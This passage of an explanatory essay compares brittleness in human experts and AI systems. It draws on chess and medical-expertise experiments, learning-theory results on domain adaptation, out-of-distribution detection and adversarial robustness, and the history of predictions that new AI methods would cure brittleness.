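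These studies have a selection problem similar to the one in the WILDS image tests. Wiley was collecting cases in which novices beat experts, and Kilov was collecting evidence of brittleness, so neither list shows how often a change of conditions has this effect.

### A familiar move that hides a better one

Bilalić and colleagues objected that a bridge expert is not an expert in a new game with different rules, so they used ordinary chess. They showed strong players a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a famous sequence in which a player gives up the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players were told to find the shortest win and had unlimited time.

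Players who missed the shorter win then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move win. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

| Level | Found the shorter win with the familiar one present | Experts' forecast |
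|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not asked |
| International master | 50% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 59% |

Weaker players saw only the second position. Among players rated two standard deviations above average, 63% found the win, compared with 13% of those one standard deviation above and none of the average players. The familiar move therefore lowered the experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations below them.

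The figure for grandmasters is probably too high, since the curve Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance. Seeing the position a second time might also have helped the other players. An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma avoids the second problem by using separate groups of six matched players. When a familiar solution was on the board, 11% of the chosen solutions were the best one, while 69% of players found the best one when the familiar solution was absent.

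All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find one gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed. They had no sign that they should keep looking, because the move they had already found did win.

This looks very much like the car wash question, where the distance outweighed a fact that the models knew, just as the smothered mate hid a win that the chess players knew. The chess players' mistake was less serious because a five-move checkmate still wins the game, whereas someone who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car.

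Ordinary people can acquire this sort of rigidity within minutes. In Abraham Luchins's experiments, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. They then tried a puzzle that needed a simpler method, and 64% failed it, compared with only 5% of people who had not done the first five.

### Doctors, one case at a time

Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The experiment is good evidence that anyone searching for one thing can miss another. Although people often cite it as a failure of expertise, it gives little reason to think that training made the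 radiologists worse, because none of the 25 untrained observers saw the gorilla either.

A change in how doctors receive information can hurt experts in particular. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first made trainee doctors more accurate but dermatologists and family doctors less accurate, even though everything on the list was true. Presumably the experts had a routine for picking out what mattered, and the list disrupted it.

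Expertise also varies within a single field. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that how well a doctor handled one case was a poor guide to how well the same doctor would handle another. It is tempting to conclude that there is no general skill in diagnosis, but a single case is also a very noisy measurement. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of *r*, then average scores on two separate sets of *n* cases should have a correlation of

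*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With a low *r* of 0.2, scores on two sets of 20 cases would correlate at 4 / 4.8 = 0.83. Doctors could therefore differ quite reliably in overall skill even though a single case is a poor measure of it. The same caution applies to judging a language model by one question.

Kilov's evidence on surgeons has a similar weakness. Only practice on a virtual-reality simulator predicted surgeons' scores on it; their years of experience and the number of keyhole operations they had performed did not. Kilov takes this to mean that surgical skill is extremely narrow, but it could also mean that the simulator was not much like surgery.

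### Routine and adaptive experts

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and can invent new ones. Next Level Lab's *Adaptive Expertise* (2021) introduces the subject with the example of Malik, who has spent ten years making die-cast machine parts and has learned the fine adjustments that give consistent dimensions and a smooth surface. Suppose his factory switches to an alloy that shrinks more as it cools. Malik can work out new adjustments if he knows that the old ones compensate for shrinkage, but if he knows only which ones worked, he has to start again by trial and error. This difference is close to the one between deep and shallow expert systems.

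The distinction is easier to define than to test, because an expert who copes with a new case may have seen something like it before. Bilalić and colleagues explain their grandmasters' apparent adaptability by suggesting that the shorter win was stored firmly enough in memory to come to mind within a few seconds, which would again be better coverage. Either way, the results count against the idea that more expertise always makes people more rigid, since the strongest players were the least affected. Dane, in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, argues that rigidity is avoidable because it also depends on an expert's working environment and focus of attention.

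In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement for decades, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' good decisions, agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The task has to be predictable, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Larrick and Feiler add that the feedback should be immediate and accurate. Chess meets these conditions. Early studies found practising clinical psychologists no better at psychological diagnosis than psychology students, which suggests that diagnosis did not meet them.

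Both conditions concern the setting in which the expert learned, much as a test on familiar data covers only the kind of data a machine was trained on. An expert who meets both can still fail on an unusual case, as the chess masters showed. An expert's confidence is not much of a safeguard either. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

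### What experts have to fall back on

Experts outside their usual range can still use general knowledge, ask for help or learn the new task. The evidence for these abilities is uneven.

Larrick and Feiler cite a finding about kidney specialists that is the closest match to Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer in the use of general knowledge. Faced with a complex pattern of symptoms, the specialists relied on basic science more than medical students did. Farther from their own field, experts fall back on the ordinary abilities that everyone has. Kilov describes a study in which air-traffic controllers, whose work requires them to keep track of many things at once, did no better or worse than the general population at remembering shapes and colours. This is evidence that their expertise was narrow, but also that they could still perform at an ordinary level outside it. That level isn't very high,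 since more than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question wrongly chose to walk.

Doctors routinely ask for help by referring patients to one another. But a person has to recognise the need first, and experts do badly at this. Wiley cites a study in which experts in physics and music overestimated how well they had understood a text in their own subject, while non-experts judged their own understanding more accurately. The forecasts in the chess experiment were wrong by 36 to 59 percentage points, and one forecaster insisted that no master would miss the shorter win. The chess players worked alone, so the experiment can't show how many would have asked a colleague in real life, but they had little reason to ask because they believed they had solved the problem.

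The evidence for quick learning is better. Listeners adjust to a new voice within a few syllables, and some members of the public finished each of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. But what people learn can be narrow. In another of Saariluoma's experiments, ten of 12 chess players missed two shorter wins. After practising one of these wins, they used it when the same position came up again but still overlooked the other. Twelve hours of practice at Tetris, a game of rotating and fitting blocks, made beginners better at rotating similar blocks but did not improve their general spatial ability. Quick learning is also no longer unique to people, since the strongest models now play the ARC-AGI-3 games well.

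### Comparing people and machines fairly

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics, between competence and performance, to comparisons of people and machines. Competence is what a person or machine knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular test. Someone who fails to read a page in tiny print may still know the language well. Similarly, people may resist adversarial pictures partly because their eyes can't detect the tiny changes, rather than because they understand the pictures better.

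Firestone suggested giving machines human limits, for example by blurring pictures as the eye does, or giving people the limits of machines, for example by showing a picture only for an instant. Where neither works, researchers can give people and machines versions of the task that suit their abilities, even if the versions look different. On this view, a model playing ARC-AGI-3 should keep its reasoning between moves, and listeners in a speech test should not replay the recordings.

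The distinction can also become an excuse, because a system's defenders can blame any failure on performance rather than competence. The way to prevent this is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again, as Bilalić and colleagues did by moving one bishop. Spiess and colleagues did much the same when they told GPT-5.2 that a program might stop with an error. Such a hint must not give away the answer, and even a good one doesn't help a user who doesn't know to provide it. No change of wording could have helped QMR diagnose the 17 Calgary patients whose diseases were missing from its knowledge base, so that failure was one of competence.

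A fair test of brittleness also has to compare how much performance drops, as well as scores, in people and machines with similar experience of the original task. To test whether a bridge program is more brittle than people, researchers should change the rules for both the program and bridge players of about the same strength. Members of the public would get only slightly worse under the new rules, because they have little skill at bridge to begin with.

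By that standard, human expertise can also be narrow and fail abruptly. A small change in conditions can remove most of an expert's advantage, often without the expert noticing. Experts mostly keep the competence of an ordinary adult, though. MYCIN never had that competence, and the speech recognisers of the 1990s lacked it in loud noise, when they got almost every digit wrong. Language models have a lot of general knowledge, so their failures are closer to those of the chess masters. But early in 2026 their basic competence was still less dependable than a person's. Most of the models that Wunderlich tested never got the car wash question right, while most people did, even in a hurry.

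## Theorems about learning from finite experience

Human experts and machines both learn from a limited number of cases, so anything that learns this way might have to be brittle somewhere. Several theorems are relevant, but most prove only that a failure must exist under certain assumptions, not that failures must be common, sharp or unnoticed.

### How often the next case is of a new kind

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed to know how likely the next item was to be one they had never seen. Good published their answer in 1953. If *N₁* kinds have turned up exactly once in *N* cases, then

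P(next case is of a new kind) ≈ *N₁* / *N*

Suppose a clinic has seen 10,000 patients, and 1,200 diagnoses have come up only once. The chance that the next patient has a diagnosis new to the clinic is about 12%. This is because a record picked at random from the 10,000 has exactly a 12% chance of being the only one with its diagnosis, and the next patient is related to the 10,000 records in almost the same way as the picked patient is to the other 9,999.

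The estimate requires the cases to be independent and to keep coming from the same source, but it needs no assumption about how many kinds exist. Kalai and colleagues apply it in their argument about birthdays that appear only once. The estimate divides by the number of cases, not the number of kinds. Bikel found that more than half of a parser's distinct contexts occurred only once, but this doesn't mean that more than half of the contexts in the next article will be new, because the common ones recur so often.

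New cases can therefore be frequent even after long experience, but a system does not necessarily fail on them. If every distinct sentence counts as a kind, nearly every sentence is new, and parsers still analyse most of each one correctly. The estimate also may not hold if the source of cases changes. A clinic that moves to another country may see far more than 12% new diagnoses.

### No free lunch

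Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem. Let *f* be a rule that gives the right answer to every possible case, and count a learner's errors only on cases outside its training data. Then for any two learning methods A and B,

average error of A over all *f* = average error of B over all *f*

Three unseen cases with yes-or-no answers have eight possible sets of correct answers. Whatever a method predicts, one of the eight sets makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Averaged over the eight sets, every method gets 50% of its predictions right, including one that predicts the opposite of what its training data suggest.

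The average gives every rule equal weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. For 20 unseen yes-or-no cases there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and only two give the same answer in every case. The usual reply, which is correct, is that the real world does not pick its problems by giving every possible rule equal weight. Gildea's newspaper-trained parser did fairly well on fiction, which would be very unlikely if the structure of unseen sentences were random.

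No method can do well on every conceivable task, so a learner's success depends on assumptions that suit the task. The theorem does not show how often those assumptions fail on tasks that people care about.

### A ceiling on the loss from one source to another

Theorems about transfer are closer to the experiments on parsers and classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare a classifier's error on the kind of data it learned from, the source, with its error on another kind, the target. For yes-or-no classifiers from any given family, they prove that

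target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how much the source and target data differ in ways that classifiers in that family can detect. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the source data and some fraction of the target data, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

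Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5% of its original users' mail. Suppose the best joint filter misclassifies 2% of their mail and 4% of a new user's, so λ is 6%, and ½*d* is 10%. Then the original filter misclassifies at most 5 + 10 + 6 = 21% of the new user's mail.

The proof takes only a few steps. Whenever the two filters disagree about a message, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 + 2 = 7% of the original mail. They can therefore disagree on at most 17% of the new user's mail. The joint filter is itself wrong on 4% of that mail, which brings the total to 21%. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating *d* from a sample.)

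This upper bound does not predict the actual error, and it is often too high to be useful. Ben-David and Blitzer's team trained classifiers to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing as the target. The distance from books or DVDs to clothing was alone well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The distances were still informative, because more distant products produced higher errors.

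Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source from target. If its error rate is *e*, ½*d* is at least about 1 − 2*e*. Zech and colleagues' second network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so for networks of that kind ½*d* would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Yet their pneumonia networks lost only a moderate amount of performance when moved between those hospitals.

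The same theory covers what to do with a few labelled examples of the target. For classifiers with 1,601 adjustable weights and a total divergence of 0.715, roughly the values for the reviews, the best policy changes at

1,601 / 0.715² ≈ 3,130 target examples

Beyond that number, the upper bound on error is lowest if the developer ignores the source data completely, however much there is. Daumé found something similar in practice when adding newspaper text to a small set of medical abstracts made a part-of-speech tagger worse.

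### When no learner can be sure of transferring

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learner with labelled examples of the source but only unlabelled ones of the target can be guaranteed to do well when ½*d* or λ is large. This holds even under covariate shift, the assumption that the same case always has the same right answer in both places.

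One of their examples can be pictured as a street of numbered houses. The learner must draw a single line across the street and answer "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Its labelled examples are all odd-numbered houses, where the answer is always "no", but the target is the even-numbered houses, where the answer is always "yes". Any stretch of the street contains nearly the same share of the labelled examples as of the target, so ½*d* is tiny. The learner sensibly answers "no" everywhere and gets almost the whole target wrong.

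The general proof uses two worlds that give the learner exactly the same data but have opposite answers on the target. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, so in one of them it does no better than guessing. It also has no evidence that anything is wrong. But which world is the bad one depends on the learner, and a few labelled even-numbered houses would remove the problem.

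Making a network's features match across source and target data doesn't avoid this difficulty. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, yet the network fails on the target. This may help explain why methods such as CORAL gained so little over ordinary training.

There is a more encouraging result for a source that covers the target thinly but completely. Suppose that every case is at least *C* times as common in the source as in the target, and that the right answers are the same. Then, as Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, explains,

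target error ≤ source error / *C*

If *C* is 0.2, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 5%. This bound makes the case for broad training data precise, but it helps only when the source error can be made small. If a source error of 10% is unavoidable, for example, the bound on the target error is 50%, which is too weak to be useful.

Reaching a low error may also take far too many examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even when *C* is at least ½ and the learner knows a very simple family of rules that contains a perfect rule for the target. Their lower bound is roughly the square root of the number of possible cases. For patients described by 100 yes-or-no facts, the bound is about 870 trillion examples when a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure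 are allowed.

That number applies when similar patients need not have similar answers. If they usually do, a learner can copy the answer of the most similar source example, but it needs many more examples as the number of measurements rises. With ten measurements per case, halving the part of the error bound that depends on sample size takes 2,048 times as many examples.

### Whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar cases

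A system with finite experience could avoid failing without warning by declining every case that was not identical to one in its training data. The practical problem is to decline unfamiliar cases while accepting most familiar ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study learners that see only familiar cases in training. If α is the share of unfamiliar cases in use, a detector's error is

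(1 − α) × share of familiar cases rejected + α × share of unfamiliar cases accepted

Detection is learnable if, with enough training examples, the learner comes as close as one likes to the best available detector in every situation under consideration. This provably requires a single detector that is nearly the best on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

The requirement fails when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Suppose no detector can distinguish 20% of the familiar pictures from 50% of the unfamiliar ones, but a detector can separate all the others perfectly.

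| Share of unfamiliar cases | Error if it accepts the shared pictures | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 60% | 30% | 8% |

The right choice depends on α, and no quantity of familiar pictures can reveal α.

Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem gives little reassurance in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) adds a necessary condition for detectors scored by AUC instead.

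Learning to detect unfamiliar cases is easier if a gap of at least some distance τ separates them from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a cautious method that accepts a case only if the examples so far rule out its being unfamiliar. With a gap of τ, the method accepts anything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and it rejects familiar ones less often as it sees more examples, much as the thyroid program's warnings should have become rarer as its recorded ranges widened. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this gap.

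House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in both subject and style, which is the kind of difference that makes detection learnable. The filter that Nalisnick and colleagues tested therefore failed because of its method rather than a theoretical limit. X-rays from a new hospital are harder to detect as unfamiliar, because many may look just like the old ones. But the network may also read those X-rays correctly. All these theorems concern detecting unfamiliar cases, which is not quite the same as detecting errors.

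### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Small deliberate changes fooled every network that Szegedy and colleagues tested, so theorists have asked whether any classifier could escape them. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat pictures as points on a sphere in *n* dimensions. They choose any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere. The chance that a random picture from this class is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a misclassified point is at least

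1 − *V* √(π/8) exp[−(*n* − 1)ε²/2]

Here *V* is the density of the class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. If two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, *V* is 2. In that case, with 3,072 dimensions and an ε of 0.1 (opposite points on the sphere are 3.14 apart), fewer than one picture in a million is safe. This is because in many dimensions almost all of a large region lies close to its boundary.

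The theorem's guarantee depends on the size of *V*. If *V* is a billion instead of 2, the formula gives a negative number and the theorem guarantees nothing. *V* could easily be that large, because real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. Shafahi and colleagues claim inevitability only for certain classes of problem.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to resist such changes. In their example, one strong feature indicates the right answer with probability *p*, and thousands of weak features each lean very slightly towards it. A classifier that adds up the weak features can be almost perfect. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by a tiny amount can make them all lean the other way. If a classifier's ordinary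 error is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

δ*p* / (1 − *p*)

When the strong feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the features.

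A third result concerns size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with *p* adjustable parameters that fits *n* examples of *d* dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Leaving out constants, the steepness of its output, meaning how fast the output can change as the input changes, must be at least about

√(*nd* / *p*)

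A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels each. About 60,000 parameters are enough to memorise the labels, but the steepness is then at least about √784 = 28. Reducing it to about 1 requires roughly 47 million parameters. The law assumes noisy labels and well-spread data. The size it gives is necessary for a smooth fit but may not be sufficient. The law also gives some reason for optimism, since developers can build larger models.

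Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) answer the more pessimistic results with measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. Researchers usually allow an attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.031, about a seventh of that. Unlike the classes in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, these do not overlap, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist for such pictures. Yang and colleagues blame the trade-off seen in practice on training methods.

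Their reply is convincing that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but less convincing that a program can learn one. A program that copies the label of the nearest training picture would be perfectly accurate and robust on the training pictures, yet it would get many new ones wrong. Nobody has shown whether learning from a realistic number of examples must lead to adversarial weakness on natural pictures.

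### Robustness and causal models

A shortcut such as using grass to recognise cows fails when a cow is on a beach, because grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

An agent is any system that makes decisions to achieve a goal. In this setting, it makes one decision and gets a score. A causal model of the agent's surroundings lists which variables directly influence which, with the probabilities involved. Unlike a table of correlations, it gives the results of interventions, such as curing everybody of a disease. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average score falls below the best possible.

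The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the circumstances that determine the score, and that the best decision depends on those circumstances. The agent must also keep its regret below δ after every change that acts on a single variable and every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred, but gets no chance to practise. For almost all tasks of this kind, an observer could then work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The error in each of the model's probabilities is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

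A simplified example shows how the observer does it. A doctor scores a point for correctly answering whether a patient has a disease, without seeing the patient. Suppose that a share *r* of patients would normally have it, but a treatment has cured a random share *q* of everybody. The best answer is "yes" as long as

(1 − *q*)*r* > ½

If the doctor switches to "no" when *q* reaches 0.375, then *r* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Now suppose an intervention makes every patient smoke, and the doctor switches at 0.444 instead. Then *r* is 0.9, so the doctor's decisions imply that smoking raises the risk from 80% to 90%, even if the doctor never wrote this down.

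It follows that an agent without a good causal model must do badly after at least one of these changes. Ordinary training data may not be enough to prevent this failure. For example, data from one hospital can show how often diseases and symptoms occur together, but in general it can't establish which causes which. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

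The theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable that affects the score, including changes that nobody will ever make. An agent could therefore lack an accurate model and still handle everything it encounters in use. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would imply a less complete model.

Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals over several steps in a fixed environment, and also proves that an agent looking only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem in 2025 to decisions that do affect the surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on regret for the worst goal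 with a limit on average regret, which is closer to what developers measure. Even then, an agent's decisions do not reveal what would have happened in the same case if it had acted differently.

### Two models of uneven capability

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why AI systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem similar, a pattern that Andrej Karpathy named "jagged intelligence". *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) attributes the pattern to training. Each training step pushes some abilities forward more than others, and Shu and Wei argue that if the total push is uneven, the gains must be uneven too.

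This is close to true by definition, because they assume that each ability's gain is between α and β times the push it receives, where α and β are fixed. Their main theorem also has a gap. Suppose training first gives one ability one unit of push, and it gains 2 points, then gives another ability two units, and it also gains 2 points. The assumption allows this if α is 1 and β is 2, and the gains are even although the push was not. The theorem holds if α and β are equal. Their prediction that early unevenness in training will forecast later unevenness in ability is more interesting, and developers could test it.

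The model in Gans (2026), *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, is more informative. Tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the right answer at random points on it, with λ of them per unit of length on average (a different λ from the one in the transfer theorem). Between these points the right answer wanders randomly, and the system estimates it from the two nearest points. At a distance *x* from one end of a gap of length *L*, the expected squared error is

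*x*(*L* − *x*) / *L*

Users' tasks fall in long gaps more often than in short ones because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When points are placed at random, the gap around a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap, and the average error is 1/(3λ). A test that gave every gap equal weight would show only half the average error that users encounter.

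Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the short ones. Fried and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since neural parsers reduced the absolute loss on new kinds of text but not the relative loss. However, the ratio stays constant because the points are placed at random. Developers could make the system more even by finding the longest gaps and filling them first, which Gans treats as a separate kind of investment.

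The model also gives a value for warnings about expected error. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1 point, declining to use the system scores 0, and errors lose just enough points that using it for everything also averages 0. By Gans's formula, a user who could see the expected error of each answer, and used only those with a positive expected score, would average about 0.34 points.

In this model, the expected error rises from zero at the same steady rate next to any known point, whether the gap between known points is long or short. Accuracy therefore degrades gradually, with no knowledge cliff. Failures seem abrupt only because users cannot see where the known points are.

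## Past predictions of a cure and the argument from history

The theorems don't determine how brittle any particular method will be, so people who make forecasts about AI often argue from its past. Supporters of each new approach have promised to fix the brittleness of the last one. According to an undated university lecture, *AI and Brittlenss*, AI researchers "frequently propose magic bullets" for the problem. Its example is Marvin Minsky, who expected better search methods to solve it. Critics conclude from the same history that the next fix will fail too.

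### Holland's classifier systems

In 1986, the computer scientist John Holland published a chapter called "Escaping Brittleness", about rule-based programs that write their own rules. In a book published the same year, Holland and colleagues promised learning without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*).

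Suppose a robot frog describes each object it sees with three digits, for whether it is moving, small and striped. One rule reads "1##: snap", where # matches either digit, so it covers everything that moves. Another reads "111: leave alone", and covers wasps. A wasp matches both rules, and each makes a bid:

bid = β × specificity × fitness

Here β is a constant well below 1, specificity is the share of the rule that is not wildcards, and fitness reflects the reward the rule has earned. If β is 0.1, both rules have a fitness of 30, and only the three digits count towards specificity, then the general rule bids 0.1 × ⅓ × 30 = 1 and the wasp rule bids 3, so the wasp rule usually wins. When a small moving object without stripes appears, only the general rule matches, so the frog still has a rule to follow. The general rule is a simple form of the general knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum found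 missing in expert systems.

A winning rule gives its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and the last rule to act receives any reward from outside. Over many rounds, credit passes back to the early steps that made the reward possible. The program also makes new rules by copying two fit ones, cutting both copies at the same point and swapping the ends. For example, cutting 000:000 and 111:111 after the second digit produces 001:111 and 110:000. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) quote Holland as calling competition among rules "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty", because new rules don't interfere in familiar situations but are available for unfamiliar ones.

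Researchers found it hard to get the full system to behave as Holland had intended, and interest waned. Later work found that one likely reason was competition between rules. Suppose snapping earns 100 points for an edible insect and nothing for a wasp, and one insect in ten is a wasp. The snapping rule then averages 90 points. If leaving a wasp alone always earns 50, the snapping rule has more offspring. Unless similar rules have to share their rewards, it can drive out the wasp rule, and the program loses the knowledge it needs for the less common case.

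In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced a version called XCS, which judges a rule by how accurately it predicts its reward. The wasp rule survives because it always earns 50, which makes its reward easy to predict. Bull and Kovacs report that XCS solved several well-known test problems optimally and often did very well in applications such as data mining. These results show that rules can adapt without a human author, but they are weak evidence about how XCS performs on tasks it hasn't learned. Forrest and Mitchell note that other kinds of reinforcement learning are now more popular, though Holland's way of passing credit back anticipated some of them.

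### Graceful degradation in neural networks

Also in 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues claimed that neural networks degrade gracefully without anyone having to design them to. One of their examples is a tiny network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four input units, each set to +1 or −1, connect to every output unit with a strength of +0.25 or −0.25. The signs are chosen so that all four inputs push each output the right way, for a total of 4 × 0.25 = 1. If one input is missing, the total is still 0.75. Reversing inputs does more damage:

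| Inputs reversed | Total (positive is right) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 0.5 |
| Two | 0 |
| Three | −0.5 |

The claim is correct for the faults they had in mind, incomplete inputs and damage to the network. An unfamiliar case is different because the connections may be wrong for it even when all the inputs are present and accurate. The total also falls gradually, but a program that has to answer "rose" or "not rose" changes its answer abruptly when the total crosses zero. The language models' scores for walking and driving to the car wash behaved the same way.

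A neural network adds up many small contributions, which makes it tolerant of random errors but vulnerable to adversarial examples. The property that supported the claim of graceful degradation therefore also helps explain some of the sharpest failures researchers later found.

The group also expected networks to generalise. One network trained on the past tenses of English verbs added "-ed" to verbs that were not in its training data, though it also produced the incorrect form "camed". Mitchell (2021) says in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on relatively simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems.

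### Statistics, deep learning and language models

Supporters of statistical methods in language made more modest claims. Earlier researchers had hoped to write down all the rules of language, which Dhar reports proved exceedingly difficult. Researchers turned to learning from data mainly to avoid writing the rules by hand, and Halevy, Norvig and Pereira later defended it as a way to cover most of what people actually write. For parsers, it achieved much of what its supporters had promised, but speech recognisers that also learned from data still failed badly in noise.

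The claims for deep learning were bolder. Mitchell quotes Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. This prediction has held up well for recognising pictures and speech, but less well for the car wash question, which most people got right even in a hurry. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, thought that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections instead of billions, and was sure that better hardware would make that possible. Larger networks did become far better readers. But both forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, not how it would behave just outside its familiar range.

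Dhar wrote in 2023 that with language models, knowledge could now "transfer seamlessly across applications and to novel situations". The same paper reports that ChatGPT got the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase wrong. Later models resolve that sentence easily, but they have made similar mistakes on less familiar questions, so "seamlessly" was too strong.

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins both argued that computers would never drive cars. Dreyfus argued that driving depends on human skills that nobody can turn into explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, partly because networks can learn from examples instead. Enthusiasts were also wrong about driving. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted that there would be 10 million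 self-driving cars by 2020.

### The argument from history

The simplest argument from history is that every AI paradigm so far has been brittle, so the current one is too and will remain so. Mitchell's version is the best and more careful. She describes a cycle in which a breakthrough leads to confident predictions and heavy investment, then to disappointment and a loss of funding known as an "AI winter". Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Expert systems and the first revival of neural networks raised similar hopes in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade another winter had begun.

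Mitchell argues that deep learning can be brittle "like all AI systems of the past". Her argument is stronger than a list of failures because she also gives reasons. Expert systems lacked the common sense that human specialists use without noticing, and deep networks learn shortcuts. In both cases, people took good performance on a narrow task as a sign of broader ability. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

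Mitchell expects the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue, but she does not predict permanent brittleness and leaves open whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding. More than five years later, investment has grown and no AI winter has come. Her forecast had no date, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that brittleness and commercial failure need not go together. Gill's survey of abandoned expert systems also suggested this.

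Brachman and Levesque made a more specific argument in 2022, and it has held up better. They wrote that a system could store any number of everyday facts and still lack common sense, because common sense also requires using the right fact at the right time. Four years later, models that could state the relevant physical facts when asked separately still went along with impossible requests. The forecast, which was based on a cause of brittleness rather than a count of past failures, held for these models even though Brachman and Levesque were writing mostly about projects such as Cyc.

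### A wider range

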